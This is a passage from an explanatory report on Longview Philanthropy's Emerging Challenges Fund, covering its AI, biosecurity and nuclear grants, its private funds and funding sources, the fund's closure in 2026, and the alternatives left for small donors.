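The policy grants supported work on governing advanced AI in the United States and Europe, including programmes that bring skilled people into government and US-China discussions on AI and arms control. The research grants went to groups that test what AI systems can do, study whether AI could help people misuse biology, and examine the wider effects of rapid AI progress on society. Earlier grants, such as those to METR, Horizon and Pacific Forum, covered several of the same themes, but Longview does not say in its post whether any of the six were renewals.

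The number of donors in 2025 is also uncertain, because the figure of 2,171 may include people who gave only in previous years. Longview Philanthropy wrote in its 2026 closure notice that "more than 2,000" donors had contributed since the fund's launch. If 2,171 people had given in 2025 alone, the total for all years should have been noticeably higher, unless nearly all the earlier donors gave again. If the figure does include earlier donors, fewer people gave in 2025 and their average gift was larger.

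By 2025 nearly all of the fund's work involved AI. Longview's description mentions biology as something AI might help people misuse, and arms control as a subject of talks that also covered AI. It mentions no project solely on pandemics or nuclear weapons. The move away from biosecurity had started in 2024, when the only biosecurity work was part of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's grant. In each of the first three rounds, biosecurity projects had received between 29% and 34% of the money.

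Longview said it was concentrating on AI because rapid progress could make biological attacks, cyberattacks and political instability more likely, which is a plausible reason. But the fund's original condition for favouring one cause was that its grants were persistently better than the alternatives. In its public posts, Longview makes a general case for work on AI but doesn't show that AI grants met this condition. By 2025, a donor who chose the ECF mainly to support several causes was getting less variety.

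### Published grants by year and field

The grants with published amounts total $2.2 million through 2024. Projects solely on AI received $1,233,000, or 56%. Without the six EU grants in that total, AI's share would have been 34%. Biosecurity and nuclear weapons each received about 13%. The rest went to organisations whose work covers several risks. Horizon is the hardest of these to classify, and counting its grant as AI would raise the AI total to $1,383,000, or 63%.

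Longview marked six grants, shown with an asterisk in the table, as also having money from its nuclear fund or from partners who followed its advice. For the five made in 2023, it described this money as additional, which implies that the published amounts came from the ECF alone. Giving What We Can's list gives the same amounts for METR, Harvard and the Carnegie Endowment, which supports this reading, but it ends in August 2023 and so cannot confirm the figures for Blueprint Biosecurity or for Brown and the Oregon Research Institute. Longview described the Pacific Forum project only as jointly funded, so its $50,000 may include a partner's contribution. These last three grants make up only about 5% of the total, so the uncertainty matters little overall.

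The table does not include 2025. Longview's closure notice gives the fund's lifetime total as more than $3.5 million, so at least $1.3 million in grants came after those listed here.

| Round | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear weapons | Several risks or general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $70,000 | SecureBio, $60,000 | Council on Strategic Risks, $15,000 | Rethink Priorities, $30,000 | $175,000 |
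| August 2023 | METR (then ARC Evals), $220,000*; Harvard University, $110,000* | Nuclear Threat Initiative, $100,000; Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, $80,000 | Carnegie Endowment, $52,000* | None | $562,000 |
| December 2023 | FAR.AI, $100,000 | Blueprint Biosecurity, $50,000* | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute, $20,000* | None | $170,000 |
| 2024 | Six EU civil society organisations, $733,000 | None | Council on Strategic Risks, $210,000 | Horizon Institute, $150,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $150,000; Pacific Forum, $50,000* | $1,293,000 |
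| Total | $1,233,000 | $290,000 | $297,000 | $380,000 | $2,200,000 |

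## Longview's major-donor work and the closure of the fund in 2026

Longview directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025 through all its funds and advice, according to its November 2025 post. Donors gave the ECF $1.5 million that year, equal to less than 3% of the total.

Most of Longview's work was for people who could give far more than the average ECF donor. *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* (2025) describes the organisation's core focus as advising people who give over $1 million a year and may later give much more. These donors may know little about AI or nuclear weapons at first, so Longview introduces them to experts and other philanthropists as well as recommending grants. Donors decide whether to fund each recommendation, and can give directly to the recipient or through one of Longview's funds. Longview also reports that it introduced three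 donors to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and that all three signed.

In 2025 Longview added a simpler service for people who wanted to give over $100,000 a year to AI work and already accepted the case for it. They could see the AI team's top recommendations or join a private fund. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the larger of the two private AI funds raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of over $600,000 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The $11.1 million was about three times what the ECF granted in four years.

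| Channel | Who could give | Who chose the grants | Reports | Grants it suited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Anyone | Longview | Public | Projects with an easily explained case, especially those that gained from having many funders |
| Bespoke advice | People giving over $1 million a year | The donor, from Longview's recommendations | Sent to the donor | Large gifts that fitted the donor's own strategy |
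| Frontier AI Fund | People giving over $100,000 | Longview | Sent to donors | Urgent, new or growing AI projects, including confidential and risky ones |
| Digital Sentience Fund | People giving over $100,000 | Longview | Sent to donors | Research and field-building on the possible sentience of AI systems |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | People giving over $100,000 through Longview; the public through Giving What We Can | Longview | Sent to donors | Policy research, dialogues between rival powers, and training |

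### What private reporting allows

Longview sends its private funds' reports only to donors, which it says allows it to support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". For example, a group advising officials on a bill that the government has not announced could lose its access if a report made the grant public. A public report on a project that looks for ways to steal an AI model, so that the developer can block them, could give attackers ideas.

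Publishing a risky grant usually does the project less harm, but Longview would have to explain to thousands of non-specialists why it had backed something that would probably fail. It is easier to satisfy a few large donors who have agreed to such bets and can question the grantmakers directly.

Private reporting means outsiders cannot see what Longview expected from a private grant or how it turned out, and independent experts cannot point out mistakes. Longview gives the donors it advises numerical predictions and a plan for monitoring each grant, but ECF donors saw much less of its reasoning. Private reporting also weakened the founders' answer to the objection about fungibility, because if an ECF grant freed up money from Longview's private donors, ECF donors had little chance of finding out what that money went to.

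In the comments under the November 2025 post, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but, with low confidence, declined to endorse the Digital Sentience Fund. There was no public list of grants, so the commenter could only predict what the fund would support, and expected miscellaneous research and unfocused field-building. The commenter thought the fund should instead start from what would make the long-term future go well and work backwards. The fund's manager replied that this was the goal and that the theoretical work the commenter favoured would rank near the top, but also thought that wider research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. The commenter still worried that new recruits would concentrate on whether present AI systems are conscious and never turn to the long-term questions.

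Longview has since been more open about what it wants to fund in this area. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, publicly invited applications for projects and fellowships on the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems.

### Who pays Longview's running costs

A profile of Longview on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the supporters who allow Longview to offer its services free, including Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Justin Rockefeller and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

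In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for Carl Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking at Longview. It added about $4 million for operating costs in December 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support*, and nearly $16 million in October 2024, according to its grants database. The last two sums total about $20 million, more than five times what the ECF had granted when Longview announced the fund's closure.

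Others paid for Longview's staff, so ECF donors received professional research without paying for it. But those who funded the staff had reason to care how much money Longview moved per hour of staff time, and the ECF did worse on that measure than the private funds.

To protect its independence, Longview Philanthropy refuses donations from companies and industry bodies with a direct commercial interest in its areas of work. It also refuses donations from the founders and board members of frontier AI companies, and from any foundations these people control. Donors cannot direct or approve Longview's evaluations or its choice of focus areas, but those it advises can turn down its recommendations.

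These safeguards are useful but have some gaps. The published rule does not mention AI companies' employees or outside investors, who can also gain when the companies do well. Employees are becoming an important source of money, and EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) describes strong interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars from these employees. The rules also do little about Longview's reliance on a single foundation. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy has dictated any of Longview's grants, but it paid much of Longview's costs, and the ECF's founders had also expected it to act as an adviser and fellow funder. ECF donors who wanted a judgement independent of Open Philanthropy's were therefore getting one that was only partly independent.

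### The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund

Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, two of the ECF's four managers, also run Longview's separate fund for nuclear risk. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the fund pays for research that gives governments proposals they can use when a political opening comes, unofficial or semi-official talks between major powers, and training for technical experts who may enter government. Its priorities include the effect of AI-enabled targeting and missile defence on deterrence, and the future of arms control now that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, has expired.

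According to Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, Longview bases its case for the fund partly on the shortage of money after the field's largest funder decided in 2020 to wind down its nuclear work.

In late 2024, when Longview announced the ECF's annual report, it called the nuclear fund public and open to all donors. A year later, it listed the fund with its private funds for people giving over $100,000. On the fund's page, Longview now asks donors to send an email. Giving What We Can does not recommend the fund but lets the public donate to it through its website. Neither organisation explains on its page for the fund whether someone who gives $50 this way would receive the private reports.

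The nuclear fund and the ECF probably supported some of the same projects. Five projects that the ECF funded in 2023 also received money from the nuclear fund or Longview's partners. The Carnegie Endowment's study of escalation and the research on bias in nuclear decisions are the most likely to have received money from the nuclear fund, because the other three concerned AI and germicidal light.

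Longview also makes nuclear grants through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which it founded with Founders Pledge, the funder PAX sapiens and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The Carnegie Corporation, Robichaud's former employer, runs the consortium, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*. The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 the members awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

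Longview helped pay for ten of the 12 projects. One was a $487,000 project by the Council on Strategic Risks to strengthen the Outer Space Treaty and deter countries from placing nuclear weapons in space. That award was more than twice the total the council received from the ECF. Longview put the cost of all the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium could fund only about 8% of what its members thought worth considering. This supports Longview's claim that good nuclear projects lack money, although the members were judging their own applicants.

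The consortium published each project's title, recipient and total award, named most of the funders, and released data on the applicants, but it did not show how much each funder paid. This was still more detail than Longview gave in its 2024 announcement of the ECF's six EU grants. Grants from large donors can be reported publicly when the work isn't sensitive.

A second call, which offered grants of $50,000 to $1 million, closed on 29 May 2026. Decisions were likely in late autumn or winter, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

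### Why Longview closed the ECF

By 17 July 2026, Longview had announced on its website that it was closing the ECF. The decision came within eight months of its November 2025 post asking for donations.

Longview Philanthropy gave two connected reasons for closing the fund: running a public fund across several causes "requires sustained time and attention", and Longview's comparative advantage is in advising major donors. It called the decision difficult and did not mention disappointing grants or a shortage of good projects.

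Two donors each giving $1 million a year, the threshold for Longview's bespoke advice, would together provide more than all the ECF's donors did in 2025. Longview also expected to direct more money in 2026 than the $50 million it directed in 2025, so time spent on the ECF would mean forgoing more money elsewhere.

The reason the fund needed so much time is less clear. The ECF made only six grants in 2025, and Longview planned to choose later ones from organisations it was investigating anyway. Much of the extra work was probably explaining grants to the public and balancing causes, which were also the main things small donors could not get from Longview's other funds.

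The Frontier AI Fund had taken over part of the ECF's purpose. Like the ECF, it had money ready for urgent work. Longview's new service for donors of over $100,000 looked for projects that the largest donors would not fully fund or that needed a wider range of donors. A charity funded by a few dozen rich donors has a weaker claim to broad public support than one funded by 2,000 ordinary donors, but few of the ECF's grants depended on that claim alone.

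Longview said the final grant round would include donations already in progress if they reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026. It planned to make the grants late in the year and publish a final report before the year ended. As of late November, the report had not appeared on the fund's page.

### What is left for small donors

Longview directed its small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. The referral was awkward because the fund had passed its money only to the ECF and the LTFF, and the LTFF was closing too.

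The LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, about ten times the ECF's total. The outgoing head explained that its managers wanted to step back because other funders had begun making many small AI safety grants and the managers had projects they thought more valuable. Some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applications and longtermist projects, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

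The successor accepts donations of any size and plans to publish quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds has hired a full-time head and begun recruiting more staff, whereas Longview responded to the demands of a public fund by closing it. But the new fund is a poor replacement for the ECF, whose donors had chosen a fund for established organisations with an easily understood case for support. The new fund mainly makes grants below $150,000 to early-stage projects, and it expects most of them to achieve little and a few to succeed greatly.

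Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators to find new funds to recommend, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for assessment in 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can aimed to have the result by December but had not published it by the start of that month. More evaluations are due in early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund.

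Money that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 still goes to the final rounds of the ECF and the LTFF. The destination of later gifts is uncertain. If the nuclear fund passes evaluation, it will probably receive a share, but Giving What We Can does not expect to give it everything, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until the 2027 evaluations, and normal quarterly payments should resume in the second quarter. If no evaluator passes, its researchers expect to choose projects themselves with expert advice.

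Money donated in October 2026 may therefore take six months or more to reach a project. Giving What We Can prefers this delay to a quicker decision based on weaker evidence. The delay could be harmful if EA Funds is right that the field must build new organisations within the next 12 to 18 months, before much larger sums arrive from people who have grown rich through AI.

Donors who don't want to wait can choose the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Giving What We Can considers all three promising but has not finished evaluating any of them. People who gave to the ECF because of pandemics have the fewest options, because the Transformative AI Fund supports biosecurity only where it involves AI, and only the Founders Pledge fund has a general remit.
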